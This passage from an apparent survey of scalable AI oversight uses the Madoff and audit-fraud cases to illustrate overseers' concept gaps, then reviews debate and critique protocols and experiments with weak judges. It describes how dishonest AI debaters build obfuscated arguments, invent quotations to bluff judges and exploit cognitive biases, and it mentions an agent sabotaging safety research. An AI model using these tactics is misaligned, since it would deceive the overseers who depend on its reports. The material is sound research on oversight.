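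Workload only partly explains why the SEC missed Madoff's fraud. Managers cared about the number of examinations completed each year, and one supervisor ended the work at Madoff's firm when the examiners wanted to continue. But the SEC spent years on Madoff, and Kotz found that many of the junior staff worked hard. When a senator asked whether more resources would have solved the problem, Kotz replied that extra people wouldn't help if they also did the wrong things.

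Poor follow-up and communication mattered more. The New York examiners testified that their assistant director never showed them the reply about the inactive account, so they were missing information, even if he lacked the concepts to interpret it. For a time, the Washington and New York teams didn't know about each other, and the New York team learned of the Washington examination from Madoff. Kotz found no evidence that bribery, pressure from senior officials or personal relationships had influenced the inquiries.

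These causes are hard to separate completely. Examiners who don't understand a business are more likely to defer to someone who does, and they can't easily tell which unanswered question deserves another week. Better knowledge might have given the junior staff the confidence to resist Madoff. But the Markopolos complaint is strong evidence that supplying a missing idea isn't enough. Someone overseeing an AI could dismiss a correct warning for the same reasons if the AI has an excellent record and the person giving the warning does not.

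Private firms did better with the same red flags, though they had no legal power to demand records. Many decided against investing with Madoff because they didn't believe that such a common strategy could produce his results. They didn't all work out what he was doing, and Kotz said that many suspected some other illegal activity. But an investor can decline to invest because an explanation is unconvincing, while a regulator needs evidence of a violation. An overseer who is free to reject a piece of work can likewise act on a doubt without being able to name the fault.

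Madoff also used the failed examinations to reassure hesitant investors, telling them that the SEC had already inspected his business. One experienced hedge fund investor had seen Markopolos's complaint but felt sure that Madoff wasn't running a Ponzi scheme, because the SEC would have read the complaint too and caught him. A check that can't detect a fault may therefore be worse than no check if other people rely on it.

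The consultants made 37 recommendations, and the SEC's examination office accepted them all. Several aimed to improve examiners' knowledge, such as by training them in how trades settle and having half the staff gain an industry qualification within three years. Another required examiners to confirm a sample of trades with an independent party. This check works even if the examiner can't follow the trading strategy.

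### Audit partners and four real frauds

Experienced auditors can also miss fraud. In *Detecting Deception*, Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues (2001) asked 24 partners in international accounting firms to review four cases based on real companies. The partners didn't know that all four companies had committed financial fraud. Many failed to detect the manipulation, though a few detected it consistently.

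All the partners had years of professional training and worked from the same material, so neither general expertise nor access to evidence explains the difference. Practice with fraud probably doesn't either, because an individual auditor seldom encounters it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the successful partners used rules of thumb they had learned from deception in everyday life. When they found an inconsistency, they interpreted it by considering what the company's managers wanted and what the managers could do to get it. The partners who failed lacked some of the accounting knowledge needed to apply this reasoning to a set of accounts.

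Suppose a shop starts the year with stock worth $10 million, buys another $50 million of goods and has sales of $60 million. If it ends the year with $10 million of stock, the goods it sold cost $50 million and its profit before other expenses is $10 million:

60 − (10 + 50 − 10) = 10

If the managers falsely report $15 million of stock at the end of the year, the profit rises to $15 million:

60 − (10 + 50 − 15) = 15

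An auditor who notices that a shop's stock has grown by half while sales have hardly moved may accept the explanation that the shop is preparing to expand. Another auditor asks what managers would do if they needed to report a higher profit, and realises that they could overstate the stock. Everyone knows that people lie to get what they want, but an auditor must also know how stock affects profit to see why managers might lie about this particular number, and then go and count what is in the warehouse.

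Johnson and colleagues tested their explanation with a computer model that used the proposed rules of thumb, and it detected the frauds in all four cases. Versions of the model altered to include each partner's errors accounted for 84 of the 96 results (88%). The explanation fits these results, but the researchers had taken the errors from the same partners whose results they were trying to reproduce. Predicting the results of new auditors would be a harder test. And since all four companies were fraudulent, these cases can't show how often the best partners would have accused an honest company.

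The explanation helps make sense of the earlier cases. The survey respondents presumably knew that sellers sometimes lie, but many didn't know enough about investment returns to see the lie in the offer. Madoff's examiners knew much more about finance and caught him in contradictions, but they didn't pursue the possibility that he had made no trades, which would have explained the contradictions.

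Asking what the author of a report wanted is a more limited method for an overseer of AI than for an auditor. It can help expose a fault that an AI system has hidden on purpose, but a fault left by selection during training may serve no goal, so the question may not reveal it.

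## How debate and critique can show a judge where to look

The accountant wouldn't need to think of starting dates if a rival AI system pointed them out. Researchers have proposed this in two forms, critique and debate, and have proved theorems about when it should work. The theorems deal well with arguments too long to check in full, but they assume the judge understands the decisive point once it is raised.

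### From critique to debate

In critique, one AI produces an answer and another describes what is wrong with it. The judge sees the problem, the answer and the criticism, as in the set-up of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), and decides whether the answer is acceptable. If the critic's reward depends on convincing the judge, a false objection that sounds right pays as well as a true one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, pointed out that a criticism can have flaws of its own, which another critic would have to expose, and so on. Their proposal lets the exchange continue until the judge can decide:

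1. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
4. One system's gain is the other's loss, so neither profits from going easy on its opponent.

The developer trains the systems on many such debates. After training, users can take the first answer without a debate. If a user then questions a single AI about its answer, no rival is there to object. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that researchers call this setup a consultancy.

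Irving and colleagues give the example of someone deciding where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The traveller could have felt sure of Bali before the passport came up, and of Alaska before the express service did. The debate should therefore continue until neither system has anything left to say that would change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels ready to decide sooner.

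The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test for each kind of question and judge.

### Settling a long dispute at one step

A judge can sometimes settle a dispute about a huge calculation by checking a tiny part of it. Suppose one AI, the claimant, says there are 26 prime numbers up to 100. There are 25, but the claimant has wrongly counted 91, which is 7 × 13. The judge can add, and can test one number, but has no time to test a hundred. The rules make the claimant say how many of the 26 are in each half of the range, and the other AI, the challenger, picks the half it disputes.

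| Range in dispute | Claimant's total | How the claimant splits it | Half the challenger disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 + 11 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 + 5 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 + 3 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 + 1 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 2 + 0 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 91 |

The two halves must add up to the total, so a false total forces the claimant to give a false figure for at least one half. After six splits, the judge only has to test 91. A range of a million numbers would take about 20 splits. If the claimant had said 25, every figure could have been true, and the challenger would have gained nothing by disputing them.

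Irving and colleagues use a larger version of this example to explain a theorem. They replace the human judge with a fast program, H, which answers yes or no:

- H(q): the judge answers the question q alone.
- ∃x H(q, x): one AI finds evidence x that convinces the judge.
- ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): one AI finds an argument x that convinces the judge despite every possible reply y.

Each further round adds another move and countermove. With only one AI, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. With enough rounds of debate and perfect play, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, which includes problems that need only modest memory but may take an astronomical amount of time. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. In it, the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge is a program that interprets every statement correctly.

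### Four steps from a fault to a verdict

A critic can't close a concept gap just by noticing the fault. In the drug trial, four things would have to go right.

| Step | In the drug trial | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The critic finds the fault | It compares the dates of death with the date the drug became available | It shares the author's blind spot |
| The critic names it | It objects that 20 of the "untreated" patients died before anyone could take the drug | It expects a different objection to win more easily |
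| The critic reduces it to something the judge can check | It lists the 20 dates, and the judge recounts the deaths without them | The only honest explanation is very long |
| The judge sees that it matters | The accountant realises that the method of counting created the benefit | The accountant thinks the early deaths belong where they are |

If each step worked 80% of the time, the whole chain would work only 41% of the time. A more capable critic mainly improves the chance of finding the fault, but may do little to help a judge who doesn't see why the fault matters.

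The rules of a debate can prevent a critic from naming a fault. Every figure in the drug summary is correct, so a critic who could dispute only individual figures would have nothing to object to. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, met this problem when they tested debate with people in all the roles. Dishonest debaters made true claims that together gave a false impression. The researchers then changed the rules so that debaters could also dispute which answer the claims supported.

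A critic also needs a way to point out what is missing. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a third program, which chose between their answers. Debate made the judging program much more accurate, but the lies that still succeeded were mostly about eights and nines. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because the debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so an honest debater couldn't show the dark gap where an eight would have had a stroke.

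Even after the accountant has seen the 20 dates, the AI that wrote the drug analysis can plausibly reply that those patients never took the drug, so they belong with the untreated. The accountant may well agree. A critic could answer by asking the accountant to imagine the same trial, with the same deaths on the same dates, but with a sugar pill in place of the drug. The summary's method would make the sugar pill appear to halve the risk of death. The accountant can confirm this by redoing the calculation, and in doing so will more or less learn the concept.

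Not every judge will follow such an argument. Markopolos named the fault in his written complaint, and SEC staff still dismissed it. Irving and colleagues worry about a judge who already holds a belief that both debaters know is false. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a debate follows only one line of argument, which may depend on a premise the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training people to judge better, or finding out which questions people judge badly and not relying on debate for those.

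### Checkable claims and testimony

A judge can test a checkable claim by looking at the place it points to, but can only accept or reject testimony on the speaker's word. Anyone who has the file can check the claim "This patient died a week before the drug arrived." A trial statistician can check "This analysis suffers from immortal time bias" because statisticians know what to look for, but for the accountant it is testimony. A concept gap tends to turn checkable claims into testimony, which leaves the judge to decide which AI sounds more trustworthy.

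Bowman describes the aim of debate as tracing each answer back to something that a human fully understood, with little deference to the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* turns a similar idea into a rule for conversations with a single AI. The user decides whether to accept an answer based only on the checks it has passed, and each check has a limited chance of passing a false claim.

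Skilled debaters can sometimes turn testimony back into a claim the judge can check. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine two AI systems, an author and a critic, arguing over a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value. The author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that relies on a library, a collection of ready-made code. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number, but needs to know that two versions of a library can behave differently to understand why it matters.

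Judges can also check some reasoning without understanding its terms. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. If a "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", and both forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, then the free functor is unique. Someone who has never met these words can see that the conclusion follows. They still have to trust the premises, although it is some reassurance that two opponents accept them. Irving and colleagues expect this to work where people can apply a concept mechanically, but doubt that it works for concepts that nobody knows how to formalise. Judging whether two groups of patients are comparable often depends on such concepts.

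### When competition informs a naive judge

Economists studied a similar arrangement long before AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when interested parties will give a decision-maker all the relevant facts. A well-informed and suspicious decision-maker may not need competition between the parties, because they can draw conclusions from what a party leaves out, as the buyer can from the seller's silence in the earlier laptop example. Competition generally isn't enough for a naive or poorly informed decision-maker. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need to know the subject or see through the parties' motives.

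That favourable result depends on several conditions:

- The parties know the same things.
- Evidence that demonstrates the truth exists, and they can all present it.
- At least one of them prefers the decision that a fully informed person would make.
- The decision-maker chooses among the options they put forward.

Suppose a drug company wants the accountant to approve the flawed analysis, and an insurer doesn't want to pay for the drug. If the insurer has the file and understands the bias, it gains by explaining the starting dates. But if the insurer is replaced by a rival drug company whose own trial has the same flaw, neither firm wants the accountant to learn about starting dates. A concept gap also threatens the condition about evidence, because the dates demonstrate the truth only to someone who can see what they imply.

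In a debate, one system's gain is the other's loss. That removes the drug companies' reason to keep quiet, as long as the debaters are free to choose their answers. If an experimenter assigns one AI the answer that the drug halves deaths and the other the answer that it cuts them by a third, both answers depend on the same faulty table, and neither AI can attack it without damaging its own case. A debater who can choose could answer that the drug does nothing, and then attack the table.

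The critic might still not raise an objection that it predicts the judge won't understand. If judges like the accountant keep dismissing objections about starting dates, training on their verdicts will teach the critic to object to the sample size instead. The judge may then reject the analysis without learning what was wrong with it, and the same objection could lead the judge to reject a sound analysis.

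Both systems may also be unaware of the fault. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model on both sides so that neither can overpower the other, but two copies of a model have learned from the same data. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared weights, data and training to make the outputs of AI systems more alike than those of human researchers. Two critics that each overlook one fault in five will together miss only one in 25 if their oversights are unrelated, but one in five if they overlook the same faults. Debaters from different developers should do somewhat better, though they may have learned from much of the same text.

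Rewarding the debaters for cooperating doesn't solve the problem. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but the judge has no independent measure of honesty, so the debaters could earn the reward by telling lies that agree.

### Arguments too long for anyone to find the flaw

In the prime-counting game, the challenger always knew which half to dispute, but Barnes and Christiano found that human debaters often didn't know which part of an argument to dispute. A dishonest debater could build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't locate, even when sure the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

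Their simplest example is a very large number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them may be beyond any available computer. The dishonest debater insists that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of those statements must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor.

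Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, since an honest debater could probably explain that testing a number is easier than factoring it. They were more troubled by ordinary physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string, because as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. The debater picks a plausible subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

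Spot checks don't help the judge much. If one step in 1,000 is false, checking 20 steps at random gives a 2% chance of finding it, so a dishonest argument nearly always passes, as an honest one does. Distrusting all long arguments would penalise honest debaters, who often need them. If an argument has 100 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the chance that all are correct is only 37%.

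Concept gaps make long arguments more common. Experts can often argue briefly because they share concepts that summarize a lot of reasoning, and they may trust those concepts from experience rather than proof. According to Barnes and Christiano, experts can justifiably be 90% confident in a claim far more often than they can write an argument for it that a layperson could verify. A judge without the concepts therefore gets either a short argument they have to take on trust or a long one in which they can miss a flaw. An AI system that reached its answer through its own concepts may also be poor at finding errors in an argument written in human terms.

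### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

An early answer to this problem was to skip the narrowing down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece works.

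Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, still narrows the dispute but no longer requires anyone to locate the flaw. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim in turn. At the last level, a human judges directly. If the prover named the right direction, its reward increases with the size of the estimator's error. It can also earn rewards along the way by exposing inconsistent estimates.

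Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover has to pick one, most likely a true one, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover does the same thing one level down, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover gets very little reward because it can't find the flaw either.

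The guarantee has a price. An honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim it puts forward, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ is a number that measures how sensitive the argument is. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain this with a vote among published papers. Suppose an AI says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so a randomly chosen one has about a one-in-four chance of exposing a false claim, and ρ is about 4. Ten random checks would expose it about 95% of the time. If only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one wrong paper is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 50.

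Prover-estimator debate rejects true claims that have no stable argument. Mathematical proofs are unstable because one false step invalidates them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check those separately. Their guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and it assumes that training finds a good estimator. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists and needn't be enormously larger than the prover, but its method of constructing one requires the true answers.

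Li and colleagues removed some of these limits with a simpler protocol. The challenger either shows that the argument is too sensitive, which makes the claimant lose, or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. Honesty is then the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. With ρ at 4 and three levels of subclaims, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, whereas checking 99 subclaims per claim through all three levels would take 970,299 checks. They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better for such arguments if it relies only on the human judge's answers and not on how the judge reaches them.

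### What the theorems take for granted about the judge

The proofs assume the judge answers the last question correctly. If all 66 papers contained immortal time bias, a trial statistician would find it in the first one she opened, but the accountant could read and pass them all.

The judge also has to recognise whether a set of subclaims supports the conclusion. The AI that wrote the drug analysis could divide "the drug halves deaths" into "the figures are correct" and "the difference isn't due to luck". The accountant checked those two things and was satisfied, but a statistician would object that they leave out whether the groups are comparable. Random sampling can't expose a false subclaim here, because both are true.

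*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a partial remedy. If people answer at most 1% of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which, the challenger could be allowed to overrule the judge on up to 1% of questions. The claimant would then win only with an argument that survives those changes. The difficulty is deciding which set of questions the 1% should be measured over. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained to win could steer the argument towards unusual questions, most of which people might answer wrongly. In the drug debate, for example, the final questions could all be about how to count patients who died early.

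People's errors may also lean in one direction. In a separate comment, Irving gives the example of using scalable oversight to check automated safety research, where people are inclined to be optimistic about new safety schemes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) describes how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI research agent won't sabotage its work. One of the argument's four main claims is that a system that does well in debates is mostly honest. But if judges lack a concept, a system can do well on questions that require that concept by telling them what they already believe.

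## Experiments with non-expert judges

Since 2022, researchers have tested how well debate works with real judges, some of them people and some weaker AI models. Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI advises the judge and may have to argue for the wrong answer. The experiments differ in why the judge can't answer alone. Early ones hid a text from the judge, and later ones used judges who knew little about the subject. Hardly any have tested judges who have no concept of the kind of error they need to find.

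### Judges who cannot see the story

The QuALITY stories that Bowman and colleagues used for sandwiching also became the standard material for debates. The debaters can read the whole story, but the judge sees only the question, two possible answers and the short passages that the debaters quote. Software checks these quotes against the text.

In early experiments in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates between people, first with one round and then with two. Neither format significantly improved judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

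Longer debates between skilled debaters worked better. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, although they saw only 3.5% of the story in the average debate. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers, misleading judges in 13% of the consultancies where it had to defend one, compared with 40% for human consultants.

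In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after reading debates between AI models, compared with 60% without help. AI judges answered 76% correctly with debate and 48% without. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to win such debates and found that AI judges answered more accurately when they judged the trained models. Training consultants, which argue for an answer without an opponent, to be more persuasive did not improve accuracy in this way.

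However, the judges in these experiments lack access to a text rather than a concept. The stories are in ordinary English, so a judge who sees the right passage can usually understand it. In the drug trial, the accountant already had the equivalent of that passage, the list of dates. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges did best when they could read the article themselves, but that kind of access wouldn't help the accountant. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only "a limited notion of expertise gap".

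In 38% of the debates that these judges got wrong, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition. The judges were reading short stories, and people who had to grasp an unfamiliar idea from an exchange of about a thousand words would presumably overlook good arguments more often.

### Non-programmers judging code

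In 2024 a group at New York University wanted to test judges who didn't understand the subject being argued, so they hired five people with no programming experience to judge arguments about code. All five had already judged debates for Khan and colleagues. Each judge saw a short function (a piece of code that turns an input into an output), one input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output was right. Either two AI debaters or a single consultant argued the case, and the judge could search the web. The group reasoned that if people who can't program could judge code, human experts might be able to supervise AI systems that understand things no human does. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots and explains why the group then dropped the project.

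| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Fairly easy functions | Much harder functions |
| AI model | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Right verdicts in debates | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right verdicts in consultancies | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Searches per debate | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Searches per consultancy | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Across both pilots, judges were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. Even that estimate assumes the verdicts were independent, but the same five people gave them all. The pilots therefore can't show that debate was worse.

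Both wrong debate verdicts in the first pilot concerned the same function, which takes two numbers, x and base. It writes down the remainder when x is divided by base, subtracts base from x, and repeats until x is zero or less, putting each new digit to the left of the others. For x = 8 and base = 3, the judge had to choose between 22 and 222 as the output.

| Step | x | Remainder after dividing by 3 | Digits so far | x after subtracting 3 |
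|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 22 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 222 | −1 |

The correct answer is 222, but the function looks as though it should return 22. It closely resembles the standard way to write a number in another base, which notes the remainder and then divides x by the base. In base 3, the number 8 is written 22, because it consists of two threes and two ones. Dividing takes x from 8 to 2 to 0, which gives two digits. This function subtracts the base instead, which takes one more step and gives a third digit.

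A debater defending 22 could truthfully tell the judge that 8 is 22 in base 3, and a web search would confirm it, but that doesn't settle what this function does. To avoid being misled, the judge has to suspect that the function might not do what it appears to do.

Even so, this is closer to a skill gap than a concept gap. Someone who learned what a few symbols mean could do the three subtractions by hand, and one judge in the first pilot reported solving a question step by step this way. The question also showed the judge 222, so the judge never had to wonder whether the obvious answer might be wrong.

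The judges' searches show a deeper lack of understanding. Several times, a judge searched for just a variable's name, apparently not realising that the programmer had made it up and that it wasn't part of Python. Looking up such a name explains nothing about the code. Like the accountant searching for a significance test, these judges couldn't tell which words were worth looking up. A commenter on the write-up suggested asking both AI systems what to search for. That seems more promising in a debate than in a consultancy, because each debater gains by directing the judge to whatever would expose the other.

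### Why the code pilots did not test debate

The write-up's author considered the test invalid because the AI systems never managed to exploit the judges' ignorance. A dishonest debater could in principle invent a false but consistent set of rules for Python that matched what an outsider would guess a word like "sorted" means. A judge who didn't look anything up could never refute it. If dishonest consultants had done this, judges should have made many mistakes, but they made one in 20 consultancies.

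The models argued poorly for wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo made vague claims about the code when the researchers wanted concrete ones. One consultant defended a wrong output by appealing to the function's "broader, metaphorical analysis of sentence beginnings". A debater in another session conceded that its own answer was implausible. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue for wrong answers if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and it sometimes switched sides on easy questions. Harder questions reduced the refusals, but the AI defending the right answer also made more mistakes on them.

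Judges could often choose correctly without understanding the code, by noticing who contradicted themselves or dodged a question. They learned more from a bad lie than from an honest explanation they couldn't follow. In the second pilot, they gave the right answer an average probability of 88% when the consultant argued against it, but only 66% when the consultant argued for it. Michael and colleagues had seen the same pattern with GPT-4.

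These clues would fail against a more capable system. One judge believed a consultant because it "provided the same evidence no matter how I asked questions". The consultant happened to be right, but a competent deceiver could have been just as consistent. The author doesn't regard the pilots as a negative result for debate, which seems fair, but they aren't a positive result either. Judges who pick the right answer by spotting clumsy lies haven't shown that they can follow a dispute about code.

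The author thought the experiment might work with a model trained to mislead persuasively. Models have become much better at programming since 2024, so the honest debater should make fewer mistakes, but researchers would still need a model that would deceive.

### People who start with the wrong belief

A more recent experiment used capable debaters and many more people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological subjects that they expected few people to know well. One was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. For each subject, they wrote a true and a false general view, and pairs of specific claims that fitted those views. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to believe that American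 policy on these aircraft in the 1970s concerned exploratory research than that it restricted an existing market.

About half the judges started with the false general view. Each judge chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The whole project collected 507 human judgements under five procedures.

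In the basic debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people). In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement under debate is statistically reliable, but the judges began below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only slightly above it, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 68%. The debate group also had more room to improve, because it started ten points lower than the consultancy group. The groups' final scores differ by nine points, which could easily be due to chance with groups of this size. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate can correct some false beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges.

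Judges were right more often when they were confident. When Carro and colleagues combined the basic debates with those from a group experiment, 61% of all judgements were right, compared with 75% of those made with at least 85% confidence. Only 28% of judgements met that threshold. Combining several judges' votes also helped, with accuracy rising from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

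AI judges gave mixed results. Among judges given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that change could be due to chance, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. Among judges instructed to hold the false general view, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8%.

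Instructing a model to believe something false doesn't remove what it learned in training, so these AI judges are a poor stand-in for a person who has never encountered an idea. The human judges are a better one, since many presumably knew little about the subjects. But because the experimenters named each subject and stated both claims, the human judges didn't have to realise that a question was missing. They had to give up a false belief, which is the problem Irving and colleagues worried about, and debate helped somewhat.

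### Weaker AI judges with nothing hidden from them

Kenton and colleagues used only AI judges, which let them run about five million model calls across nine tasks. On five text tasks, including mathematics, logic and science, judges saw everything the debaters saw and differed only in ability. Debate again beat consultancy, but whether it beat a judge answering alone depended on the judge. Debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and made no reliable difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, both did better without debate.

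Assigning the consultant's answer made consultancy easy to beat here too. When the AI could choose its answer, it was right on 84% of the questions in these text tasks, so a judge who always agreed with it would have scored 84%, compared with 50% when the answer was assigned. Kenton and colleagues therefore also analysed cases in which the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen. In consultancy, judges found the AI about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When the AI faced an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting its wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its right ones.

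*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge assess solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles. The critic, a copy of the model that had produced the solution, was free to agree with it. The accuracy score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised accuracy by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings, although one of those gains shrank to seven points with a simpler prompt. It made no reliable difference in the other two.

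The successful pairings were those in which the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. The researchers reviewed the correct verdicts for signs that judges had done their own checking. In the successful pairings, they found such signs in at least 91% of the debates. In the two unsuccessful pairings, checking fell when a critic was present, from 82% to 31% in one and from 67% to 53% in the other. Those judges tended to summarise the critic's objection as testimony.

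Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a success that resembles supplying a missing idea. The problem was to build a tree, a structure in which points branch out from a single root. A point's "subtree" consists of that point and everything below it, and the sizes of all the subtrees had to add up to a given total. The total is smallest when every other point hangs directly from the root. With n points, the root's subtree then has size n and each of the others has size 1, so:

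smallest total = n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

With three points, the total can't be below five. The AI's program rejected only totals smaller than n, so it wrongly accepted a total of three. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample cases and one trivial case, found no problem and approved the program. Like the accountant, the judge did real checks, but none of them tested the faulty part. When the critic supplied the formula and the case of three points with a total of three, the judge confirmed both and rejected the program.

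In one of the unsuccessful pairings, a program gave correct results from n = 1 upwards but failed at n = 0. The critic identified exactly that case, reducing the objection to one small test. The judge failed to run the test, drew up a table of checks in which the code had a special rule for zero, although no such rule existed, and confidently dismissed the objection.

This evidence comes from five pairings of AI models, on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The judges were also trained on much the same kind of text as the critics. The judge in the tree example may well have known about smallest totals but not thought of them, in which case the critic reminded it of a concept rather than teaching it a new one.

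### Bluffing an especially weak judge

In the successful pairings, the critic's opening statement influenced the verdicts far more than later rebuttals, which hardly changed them. Rebuttals mattered more in an experiment with a deliberately weakened judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI author and critic on mathematics problems. They switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so it could seldom solve the problems itself.

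The critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the author's solution, falsely claiming that the author had misread the question, and using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The weakened judge was easily swayed. Letting the author reply made the judge more reliable and brought the author's accuracy almost back to its level with a normal judge and no reply. But the author's replies also became more emphatic and accusatory, so the extra round didn't simply produce better arguments.

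An overseer who lacks the relevant concepts also cannot solve the problem alone, but may face bluffs that are harder to expose. Anyone can check an invented quotation against the original solution, but the accountant has no similar way to test the claim that patients who die early belong in the untreated group.

### Presentation and the judge's verdict

Judges can go wrong even when the subject requires no expertise. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), two AI systems argued over which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. Each of 369 participants read one debate, without the story, and chose the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments using one of four techniques:

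- **Anchoring:** giving information that appeared early in the debate more influence over the later argument.
- **Verbosity:** making the case at greater length.
- **Jargon:** using professional-sounding language.
- **Fallacies:** including faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.

Together, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. This happened across debates in which that side accused the real culprit and those in which it accused an innocent suspect. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant by itself, as relatively few people saw each technique.

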